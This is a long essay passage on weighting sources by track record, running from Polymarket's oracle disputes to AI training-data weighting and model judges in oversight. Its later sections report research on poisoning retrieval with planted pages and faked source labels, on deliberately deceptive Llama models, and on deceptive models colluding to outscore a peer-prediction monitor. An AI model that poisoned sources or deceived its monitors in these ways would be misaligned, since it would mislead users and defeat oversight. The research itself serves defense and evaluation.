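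A few wallets hold much of the voting power. *SoK* found that the top five controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a vote. Nine wallets cast about half the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. One person can own several wallets, so power may be even more concentrated. Because anyone can buy tokens, a large holder needn't have been right about anything.

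In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Someone proposed "yes", although Liu and colleagues say public evidence showed no qualifying agreement. Others disputed the answer, but a large holder of UMA tokens cast many votes for "yes", and the answer stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Traders who correctly bet against a deal lost their money, and anyone compiling track records from Polymarket's official results would mark them wrong.

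Other disputes are about wording. In June 2026, a $345 million contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the US and Iran, but the two countries had announced only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Even an honest voter might not have known how to vote.

Powerful voters also change what other people study. In *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, Hanke and Koppl (2026) argue that when officials can influence the events people bet on, small traders put less effort into finding the truth and more into following the officials. The same reasoning applies to large token holders. Outlook Money reports that trading shifted as people tried to anticipate the vote in a dispute over whether the US and Israel had struck Iranian facilities in February 2026. A price at that stage partly measures how people expect the voters to act.

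### Who may propose an answer

Token voting gives more power to wealthier holders, but Polymarket also restricts who can propose answers, mainly by track record. UMA token holders approved this restriction on August 6, 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives the operators' reasons. Inexperienced people were proposing wrong answers, sometimes encouraged by others who then disputed the answer for profit. The disputes delayed payouts and took up hundreds of voters' time. The new rule required an address to have made at least 20 proposals in the previous three months, with more than 95% of them right. The 37 addresses that qualified had made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Staff at Polymarket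 and Risk Labs, which manages the list, could join without a record, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*.

UMA picked the 37 for their accuracy over the same three months, which makes the gap look somewhat bigger than it is. UMA also probably measures accuracy by comparing proposals with official outcomes. An answer that nobody disputes becomes the official outcome, so a mistake that nobody notices would count as correct.

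UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% between August and the first month of the restriction. That's good evidence that the list saved people trouble, but weaker evidence about accuracy, since neither figure counts unnoticed mistakes.

Proposing is highly concentrated. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that a single address made 66% of proposals under the new system in September 2025 and 45% in November. Disputing was more spread out, with 39 addresses filing November's 64 disputes. Anyone can still dispute an answer, which limits how much harm a bad proposer can do.

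UMA soon made the list easier to join. By November 2025, an address needed only to have made at least five proposals in the past six months and got at least 95% of them right, and 177 addresses qualified. An address with just five proposals had to get all of them right. Someone who is right 85.8% of the time, like the average unlisted proposer, would do that 46% of the time, so the test is fairly easy to pass by luck.

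Finding five markets may be harder, because UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* tells newcomers to qualify on unrestricted markets, and Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* says most markets are restricted. Polymarket Guide also reports that some experienced proposers complained about being left off the first list, and that one critic said most of the listed addresses were bots.

### Making room for newcomers

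The easiest remedy is to record newcomers' answers without using them. A compiler can score a source at zero weight for a year without affecting the results. UMA could similarly let unlisted addresses register practice answers, as long as they do so before a listed address proposes an answer they could copy.

Some people won't bother to answer unless their answers affect the combined forecast, so the compiler might reserve 5% of the weight for newcomers. This can lower the forecast's score by at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 points per question, and the loss is that large only if the newcomers give the actual outcome zero probability. All newcomers should share a fixed 5%, so that nobody gains much by opening more accounts.

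Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998) describes an algorithm for cases where the best source may change. In one version, the compiler updates the weights after each question, then takes 1% of every source's weight and divides the total equally among all the sources. With two sources, the newcomer in the thousandfold example reaches the incumbent's weight after about 50 questions. If the incumbent is better by 0.05 per question, the newcomer keeps about 9% of the weight.

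This kind of sharing is most useful when a source with a long record gets worse. Under ordinary multiplicative weights, an incumbent 50 points ahead could stay in front for another 1,000 questions while a newcomer gains 0.05 points on it per question. With sharing, neither source's weight can fall below 0.5%, so the combined forecast loses at most about 5.3 points when the leader changes. If the best source never changes, sharing lowers the combined forecast's score by up to 0.005 points per question.

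Capping a source's weight limits how much harm it can do. Suppose one source is typically off by 5 points and nine others by 15, with independent errors. The ideal weight for the best source is 50%, which gives a combined error of 3.5 points. Capping it at 20% raises the error to 4.1. But if that source's typical error later grows to 30 points, the combined error is 15.2 without the cap and 7.2 with it. Caps work only if the compiler knows who owns each account. A cap on each UMA wallet would do little, because a large holder could split the tokens among many wallets.

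Keeping a separate record for each subject stops an incumbent from carrying its lead into fields where it hasn't earned one. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* proposed restricting only subjects with frequent disputes, such as sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices, which would have left newcomers other subjects in which to build a record. Over 80% of disputes ended in a ruling that the proposal was premature, and most premature proposals were in the subjects to be restricted. However, splitting records by subject makes each one shorter and therefore noisier.

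None of these remedies helps much if incumbents decide what counts as correct. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a token vote was wrong put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters the reviewer found wrong would lose their stake, part of which would compensate traders. The reviewer's decision would be final, so Polymarket would need a good way to choose the reviewer, but voters couldn't make a false answer count as correct just by outnumbering everyone else.

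### When a large weight is deserved

Some sources have a lot of influence because they are good. The Good Judgment Project, for example, based its steep weights on questions that world events had settled. Taking weight away from its most accurate forecasters would probably have made the combined forecast worse.

There is also a case for letting people with a financial stake vote on disputes, since someone with money in a market has probably read its rules. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. A prominent voter known as Scout, who admitted to regularly voting with such a stake, said the alternative was voters with no conflict of interest who were "morons". The analysis shows that conflicts are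 common, but not how often they change the result. To find out, an independent reviewer could judge a sample of disputes without seeing the votes, then check whether large holders made more mistakes when they had money at stake.

The best evidence of whether an incumbent forecaster deserves a large weight is a comparison with newcomers who answered the same questions at the same time. The comparison should cover only the period since the incumbent became influential, and only outcomes it couldn't affect. If the incumbent still does better, and the combined forecast gets worse without it, it deserves a large weight. The weight is probably entrenched if the incumbent's lead comes mostly from old scores, or disappears when judges can't see whose answer they are grading.

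Polymarket could test its list of proposers by letting anyone propose answers in a random tenth of the restricted markets for a few months. An independent reviewer would then check a sample of answers from both groups, including undisputed ones. If the restricted markets had fewer wrong answers, that would be good evidence that the list improves accuracy.

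## Weighting sources in AI training data

A language model such as ChatGPT starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then train it further, and many models also search the web before they answer. A source's record could affect what the model ends up saying in four places:

- Developers could train the model on more text from sources with good records.
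- They could label each document with its source, so that the model can learn how far to believe it.
- When the model looks something up, the search software could rank documents from reliable sources higher.
- Developers could reward the model for accurate forecasts and leave it to learn which sources help.

### Showing the model more of a source

In the first stage of training, developers grade each prediction with the logarithmic score. The model does best by matching what people write, so it learns their mistakes when most writers are wrong.

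Suppose a collection of medical text from 1984 contains 95 documents that blame ulcers on acid and five that blame bacteria. A model with no other way to choose between the two explanations would learn to give the bacterial one a probability of about 5%. If the developers showed it those five documents ten times as often, they would count as 50 out of 145, and that probability would rise to about 34%.

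Models trained on contradictory text tend to assign somewhat more probability to true statements, because these are consistent with each other and random mistakes aren't. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) measured this in small models. One with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) assigned 59% of the probability to correct answers. But when the false answers all followed one coherent rule, models of every size tested failed to filter them out. The acid theory of ulcers was also coherent, so a model would probably have favored whichever view took up more of its training text.

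Developers already favor some training text, usually by filtering for quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a model trained on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. The model averaged 56.0 on ten standard tests, against 55.7 without the filter. Such classifiers generally give high scores to text that resembles good writing, such as Wikipedia articles. A well-written 1984 textbook chapter on stomach acid would presumably pass, so results on quality filtering are weak evidence about weighting sources by whether they were right.

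### Telling the model who wrote it

Training documents normally come with no indication of their source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style.

Gao and colleagues tried adding the missing information by putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) averaged 56.7 on the ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

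*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar saving from web addresses but none from labels giving a document's topic or quality score. Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (2025) reported that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough, although combining them with web addresses brought no further gain.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's domain with a random string, the model did just as well. The labels may help simply by showing which documents belong together. The researchers also considered whether the model might learn to prioritize useful sources, and their experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

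Models may learn something about the sites themselves. On a test of common sense, a model trained with labels scored 60.9% when the researchers put the address of a trivia site before each question, and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Some of that gap could come from style, since trivia sites contain a lot of text that looks like a test.

Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with them did worse on some tasks with short prompts, because they were less able to infer the kind of document from a little text.

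The clearest evidence that a model can learn to trust a source comes from an older experiment on artificial data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, proceeded as follows:

1. Give famous people made-up names, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. Train a model on definitions of these names, along with questions and answers about the people. Each definition starts with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agree with the answers, and definitions with the second never do.
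3. Train the model on definitions of new names, using both tags but no questions.
4. Ask about the new names.

The model answered better when the new definition had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the third step rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and increased in larger models.

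When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom a new name referred to, the model did even better on names whose definitions had a third tag it had never seen than on names with the good tag. They couldn't explain this. The model seems to have learned to distrust the bad tag more than to trust the good one.

"Reliable" in this experiment also means agreeing with the rest of the training text, which is a problem for finding good dissenters. Barry Marshall's 1984 paper contradicted most of what doctors had written about ulcers, but it agrees with most of what they wrote after 1994. A model trained on text from all these years might learn to treat him as reliable, while one trained only on text up to 1985 would probably learn to treat him as unreliable. At best, this kind of learning rewards sources whose views later become the consensus.

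### Ranking what the model looks up

Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has to weight each document by its credibility, and the evidence indicates that models do this badly.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either the true answer or a third, half, two or three times that answer. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability.

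In nearly 670,000 trials, the models were barely more likely to move their answers towards a figure from a reliable site than one from an unreliable site. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at telling good sources from bad. The models included GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

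Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't necessarily help. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as right 0% of the time, when they should have ruled that answer out. In a trial described in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its documents were before answering again, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Ashkinaze and colleagues did find that some simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source before updating.

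A more promising approach is to train models to assess a source's track record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) does this for AI models that consult each other. The model uses its peers' past answers to write a profile of how reliable each one is before it sees the new question and their answers to it. This keeps a peer's latest answer from inflating its reliability rating, a precaution that would suit human compilers too.

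Developers can also put the weights into the search software. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed number for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for posts by users. A blogger's record of being right doesn't change the number. A blog post with a relevance of 0.80 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a journal article with a relevance of only 0.45, which scores 0.43. According to the paper, the numbers are assumptions about health information, not estimates from data.

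*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that keeps a running total for each source. The total rises when the source's documents contribute to correct answers and falls when they contain errors, as judged from users' feedback. A total favors sources that the system uses often. If each success adds a point and each failure subtracts one, a source that is right 600 times out of 1,000 has 200 points, while one that is right 95 times out of 100 has only 90. An average score per use, adjusted toward the overall average for sources with few uses, would be fairer. Users are also unlikely to know when a source is right and the experts are wrong.

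Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do without feedback. Their system asks every source the same set of questions and takes a weighted vote, with equal weights to begin with. It sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winning answers, turns this into a new weight, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. With *N* sources, the weight is:

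*N* × reliability − 1

With five sources, the method gives a weight of 3.5 to a source that matches the winning answer 90% of the time and −0.5 to one that matches it 10% of the time, so the second source's support counts against an answer. The method did better than ordinary retrieval in tests on four to nine simulated sources, each of which gave true or false information according to its own reliability. But it judges sources against a consensus that they help to set, so it would have reduced Marshall's weight when he was right and the consensus was wrong.

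### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The methods for sampling, labeling and ranking text all need someone or something to decide which sources are good, but training on outcomes does not. Developers give a model questions about events that happened after its original training ended, so it can't have memorized the answers. The model forecasts each question several times, and each forecast receives a reward, usually based on the Brier score. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that scored above the average for that question.

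*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. For each event, the model searched archived news as it stood on several dates and made a forecast for each date. On 230 later events, its Brier score, for which 0 is best and 2 is worst, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. After training, its logarithmic score was still 0.40 below the crowd's on average, compared with 0.73 below before training.

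Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at using it. They gave several models the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06. So most of the benefit came from improvement in turning evidence into probabilities. The small gain from better articles could reflect better search terms rather than better judgment about publications.

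Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. They present this as beating the frontier, but forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.250, and the market price scored 0.189. When the researchers gave models the price, all the models' forecasts moved towards it and none reliably beat it. Training made the smaller model much better calibrated but did not put it ahead of the consensus.

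How a model is rewarded in training can affect whether it ever says anything unusual. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, with a name and a probability. The reward was a version of the Brier score in which a correct answer given at 10% scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores -0.01. If the name really has a 10% chance, the expected reward is 0.01, barely better than the zero for declining to guess. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every correct answer raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the reward still favors stating it honestly.

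A proper scoring rule can also stop being proper once it becomes part of a training method. The standard version of the method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, this changes the probability that the model aims for. On a yes-or-no question, it becomes:

(*q*/*σ*₁) / (*q*/*σ*₁ + (1 − *q*)/*σ*₀)

Here *q* is the honest probability, *σ*₁ is how much the group's scores vary if the event happens, and *σ*₀ is how much they vary if it doesn't. Suppose *q* is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. Under the Brier rule, the ratio of *σ*₁ to *σ*₀ is then 0.6 to 1.4, which shifts the training target to 84%. As the forecasts rise, the ratio becomes more lopsided and the target rises further, until the forecasts reach 100%. Ye and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in their experiments, and forecasts improved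 when they left out the division.

Developers who don't want to wait for outcomes can reward a model for matching market prices. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this as accepting bias in return for less noise. An event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so you can't tell much from one outcome about whether 70% was right. A price of 70% is a much steadier target, but a model trained on prices learns the consensus, including its mistakes.

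### Weighting text by contrarian accuracy

A search of AI research papers found no experiment that weighted text by how often its source had been right when the consensus was wrong, though one search could have missed such work.

The closest work found to weighting training sources by their record of being ahead of consensus is a 2024 experiment by Danny Halawi and others. According to Chandak and colleagues, Halawi's team trained a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the prediction market's. This rewards disagreement with the market that turns out well, but it selects individual pieces of reasoning rather than sources with good records, so luck has a large effect on what is selected.

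Selecting reasoning by single results can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose the market correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and a model's reasoning leads it to 60% half the time and 80% the other half. The 80% forecasts beat the market when the event happens, and the 60% forecasts beat it when it doesn't. Across many such events, 70% of the selected reasoning would lead to a forecast of 80%. The average selected forecast would be 74%, four points too high, and anyone using this approach needs to correct for that bias.

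### A fair test

An experiment on contrarian accuracy could work like this:

1. Choose a cutoff date, such as the end of 2024. List sources by their audience or citations at that date, not by who now seems to have been right.
2. Collect claims whose outcomes were also known by the cutoff. Give each source an ordinary accuracy score and a relative score against the consensus, and shrink both.
3. Turn each set of scores into sampling weights with the same spread. If the top tenth of sources gets three times the average weight under one scheme, it should under the other.
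4. Train identical models on text archived before the cutoff, using equal weights, accuracy weights and contrarian weights. Train another with the contrarian weights shuffled among the sources, to see whether uneven weights make a difference by themselves.
5. Have every model forecast later events from the same documents, and compare the forecasts with the outcomes and with market prices on the same dates.

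The test should include questions on which the consensus proved right. Otherwise, a model that always contradicted the consensus would score best.

They would also need many questions. If the gap between two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about 900 independent questions for an average advantage of 0.02 to be twice its standard error. Training each model several times would show how much results vary by chance, but Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to do this in their main experiments.

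The sources with scorable records might make up only a tiny fraction of a normal training collection, in which case changing their weights would hardly affect the model. The researchers could instead take a model whose training ended before the cutoff and continue training it on scored sources alone. With even less computing, they could leave the model unchanged and use the competing weights to rank the documents it retrieves. It seems sensible to start there, because a few days of computing might show whether the weights justify a full training run.

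### How hindsight leaks in

The easiest mistake would be to score sources on events that are also in the test. Suppose a blogger predicted in 2024 that a government would fall in 2025, and it did. If the compiler raises the blogger's weight for this, the model will be trained on more of the blogger's text, including the prediction, and will then do well on a question about that government. Although every document dates from before the cutoff, the source weights leak the answer because the compiler used the outcome to set them.

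Documents can also leak the outcome a model is asked to forecast. Chandak and colleagues avoided web search engines because publishers update old articles and the order of search results can reflect later events. They instead used monthly news archives and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. More than 40% of the draft questions that passed their first checks contained the answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers.

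Afifi and colleagues allowed live searches but blocked prediction market sites, removed pages and lines that appeared to date from after the cutoff, and had a language model check what was left.

Strict filters can exclude relevant sources. In one example, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, leaving the model with material about the 2024 election. The model gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, but this doesn't show much about its ability to judge current evidence. A test with too strict a filter could miss the value of a source that was ahead of the news.

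### Less variety and more copied errors

Weighting a few sources heavily reduces the variety of a model's training data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sources and the ten with the best records get half the weight. The collection is then only as varied as about 40 equally weighted sources, by a common measure (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). If several developers used the same weights, their models would make more of the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts would help less.

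Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* shows the value of combining forecasts that differ. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions, which raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. The company then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Two came from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The Gemini and GPT-5 forecasts were so similar that combining them helped little. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were accurate and differed more from the others.

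Extra weight also applies to everything a source writes. A developer who tripled the weight of Michael Burry's writing because he foresaw the 2008 crisis would also triple the weight of his suggestion that the S&P 500 could fall below 1,900. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model tended to rely on definitions with that tag even when they conflicted with answers in its training data, so it learned the trusted source's errors too. Weighting a source separately for each subject would limit the damage, as would leaving out claims that have already proved false.

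### Text planted to influence models

Anyone can publish a web page that a model might retrieve. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) studies pages that repeat the wording of a likely question and add misleading text. Such a page can push genuine evidence out of the few documents passed to the model. An attacker can do this without changing the search software or giving the model any instructions.

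Reliability weights should help against new websites with no record. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses search rankings or reliability scores to limit the influence of planted documents. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this defense works against a limited number of them. But weights also make trusted sites more valuable to an attacker. With the fixed numbers for document types, a planted page that passes as peer-reviewed research scores more than twice as high as the same page posted by an ordinary user.

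Labels are easy to fake if they are just text. When Gao and colleagues put factquizmaster.com, a site they had made up, before the questions on a test of common sense, a model's score rose by about six percentage points. A model may therefore respond to how a name sounds, whether or not the source has a record. Developers should take labels from their own log of where each page came from and ignore any in the page itself.

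Developers could also apply a source's extra weight only to text they archived before setting that weight. Someone who bought a respected website would then gain nothing until the weights were next updated, and by then the developers might have noticed the change of ownership. The drawback is that a good source's newest claims, which are the most likely to be ahead of the consensus, would also get no extra weight.

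## Weighting judges and models in AI oversight

Even a model trained on excellent sources makes mistakes, and developers increasingly use other models to catch them. They use language models to grade tests, filter training data, reward other models and monitor them in use. People are slower and more expensive, and they often can't tell whether a long proof or a large program is right.

Model judges often disagree. When three leading models checked the same answers for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the points it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The benchmark settles disagreements by majority vote. A developer could also weight the judges by their records, or use a score that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion.

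### Peer prediction with a weak model

If a model is much more capable than its judge, it may be able to talk the judge into accepting a false answer. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed using peer prediction to avoid this:

1. Several models answer the same question separately.
2. Choose one answer to score and another model's answer to predict.
3. Calculate the probability that a third model, the predictor, gives to the second answer before it has read the first.
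4. Show the predictor the first answer and calculate the probability again.
5. The first answer's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one.
6. Repeat with the other models and predictors, and add up the scores.

If reading the first answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, that answer gains ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 10%, the answer loses 0.69. The predictor doesn't need the right answer. Its input includes three earlier questions with both models' answers, which help it learn how the two tend to differ.

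The researchers prove two theorems about the method. The first assumes that all the models and predictors start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Models can't gain by all giving the same empty answer, because reading one answer wouldn't help to predict another, so they would all score zero.

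But another equilibrium can give equally high rewards. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the predictors knew this, the answers would be just as informative.

The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as the models' and predictors' beliefs are independent draws from the same population. It also needs a limit on how strongly one answer can point to another, *I*, and on how far two models' probabilities for the same answer can differ, *L* (both on a logarithmic scale). With enough models and predictors, there is a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that no model can gain more than *ε* by being the only one to lie. The number needed of each is:

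(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × ln((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*)

Here *A* is the number of possible answers. If *I* + *L* is 1, *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 5%, a question with four options needs about 720 models and 720 predictors. A version mentioned in the proof divides by *ε*² and would require thousands. For free-form answers of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives nearly 800,000 of each. The training experiment used four models and one predictor, so this theorem can't guarantee its result.

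### How well it worked

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and had a predictor with only 135 million parameters score them. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, restored most of its lost accuracy. Training it on a judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

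The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The method repaired a model that had been taught to lie, which is different from teaching a model something new.

The researchers also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones as the size gap grew. When a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than guessing. Peer prediction improved as the gap widened and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the predictor's size.

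They suggest that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer by itself, while a weak one relies more on what it has just read. A misleading answer therefore harms a weak predictor's forecast more, and so scores lower than it would with a strong predictor. When they combined several predictors, the best results came from weighting each in inverse proportion to its size.

A weak predictor isn't just a cheap substitute for a strong one, then. In a separate test on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct:

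| Size of predictor or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but the negative ones are a serious problem because choosing the strongest predictor here would have tended to reward wrong answers. Although the method can score answers without knowing the truth, it still needs a track record to choose the predictor. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

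Across models and topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and the paper lists collusion as an unsolved problem. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored better when two of the four models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

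The method might simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with models from different families, and with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. Weak predictors again did well. This is encouraging, but the deceptive models in the main comparison had at most 27 billion parameters, and today's best models may be better at deception.

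### Giving judges a track record

A developer who can verify some answers later can save every judge's verdicts, check a random sample and weight the judges by how they did. But overall accuracy can make a judge that approves nearly everything look better than it is, as it can with Community Notes raters.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

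Suppose a judge approves exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback, approving the other 75%. An approval then multiplies the odds that feedback is valid by only 0.96/0.75 = 1.28, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is invalid by 0.25/0.04 = 6.25. If several such judges made independent errors, one rejection would outweigh seven approvals.

Jain and colleagues tried rejecting feedback whenever four of the 14 judges objected. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. They chose four because it worked best on cases people had already checked.

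They also used the judges' records to correct estimates of how much of a model's feedback is valid. If a judge approves a share *P* of the feedback, and the true valid share is *g*, then:

*P* = *g* × (approval rate for valid feedback) + (1 − *g*) × (approval rate for invalid feedback)

If the judge above approves 93% of a new model's feedback, *g* is (0.93 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 86%. Fitting all the judges together, with human-checked feedback from five models, kept the largest error to 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the four-vote veto. A developer can use this correction to estimate how many answers are bad, but not to identify which ones.

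The same arithmetic applies to human raters. If a person approves 90% of valid answers and rejects 60% of invalid ones, their rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is invalid by 0.6/0.1 = 6, about as much as the model's. Their approval multiplies the odds that it is valid by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so on a logarithmic scale it should get more than three times the weight of the model's approval. Each judge therefore needs one weight for approvals and another for rejections.

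Measuring these rates requires checking many answers when few are invalid. If 7.5% of answers are invalid, as in the student feedback, a random sample of 100 would contain only seven or eight invalid ones, so an estimated rejection rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 5 points. Jain and colleagues estimate that checking the feedback from five of their models took 200 hours of human work.

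### Votes, weights and surprisingly popular answers

For multiple-choice questions, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for a model that is right a fraction *x* of the time:

weight = ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*))

Here *K* is the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, given the right answer.

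Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others, without using the correct answers. They compared these weights with a majority vote and the surprisingly popular rule on three tasks: choosing the better of two answers, answering exam questions, and predicting whether mothers in India would listen to a health message. With four fairly strong models, the percentages correct were:

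| Task | Majority vote | Estimated accuracy weights | Surprisingly popular | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer | 72.2 | 73.7 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| Exam questions | 89.3 | 90.4 | 88.3 | 91.0 |
| Health messages | 85.2 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 |

Across 16 combinations of strong and weak models, the surprisingly popular rule beat majority vote in 15 on the first task, none on the second and four on the third. Ai and colleagues calculated each model's forecasts of the others' answers from how often the models' answers had occurred together, whereas Prelec and colleagues, who tested the method on people, asked each person what the others would say.

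Weights helped less in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study by Guneet Kohli of Apple in which nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related. Weighting the models by their accuracy on verified cases raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on three other tests. The judges' accuracy on the first test ranged only from 64% to 72%, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently. *AGORA* (2026) proves that its method of weighting judges gains more over a plain average when the judges differ more in reliability.

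A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting a model's repeated answers by its confidence. None beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests.

### When two of three judges share an error

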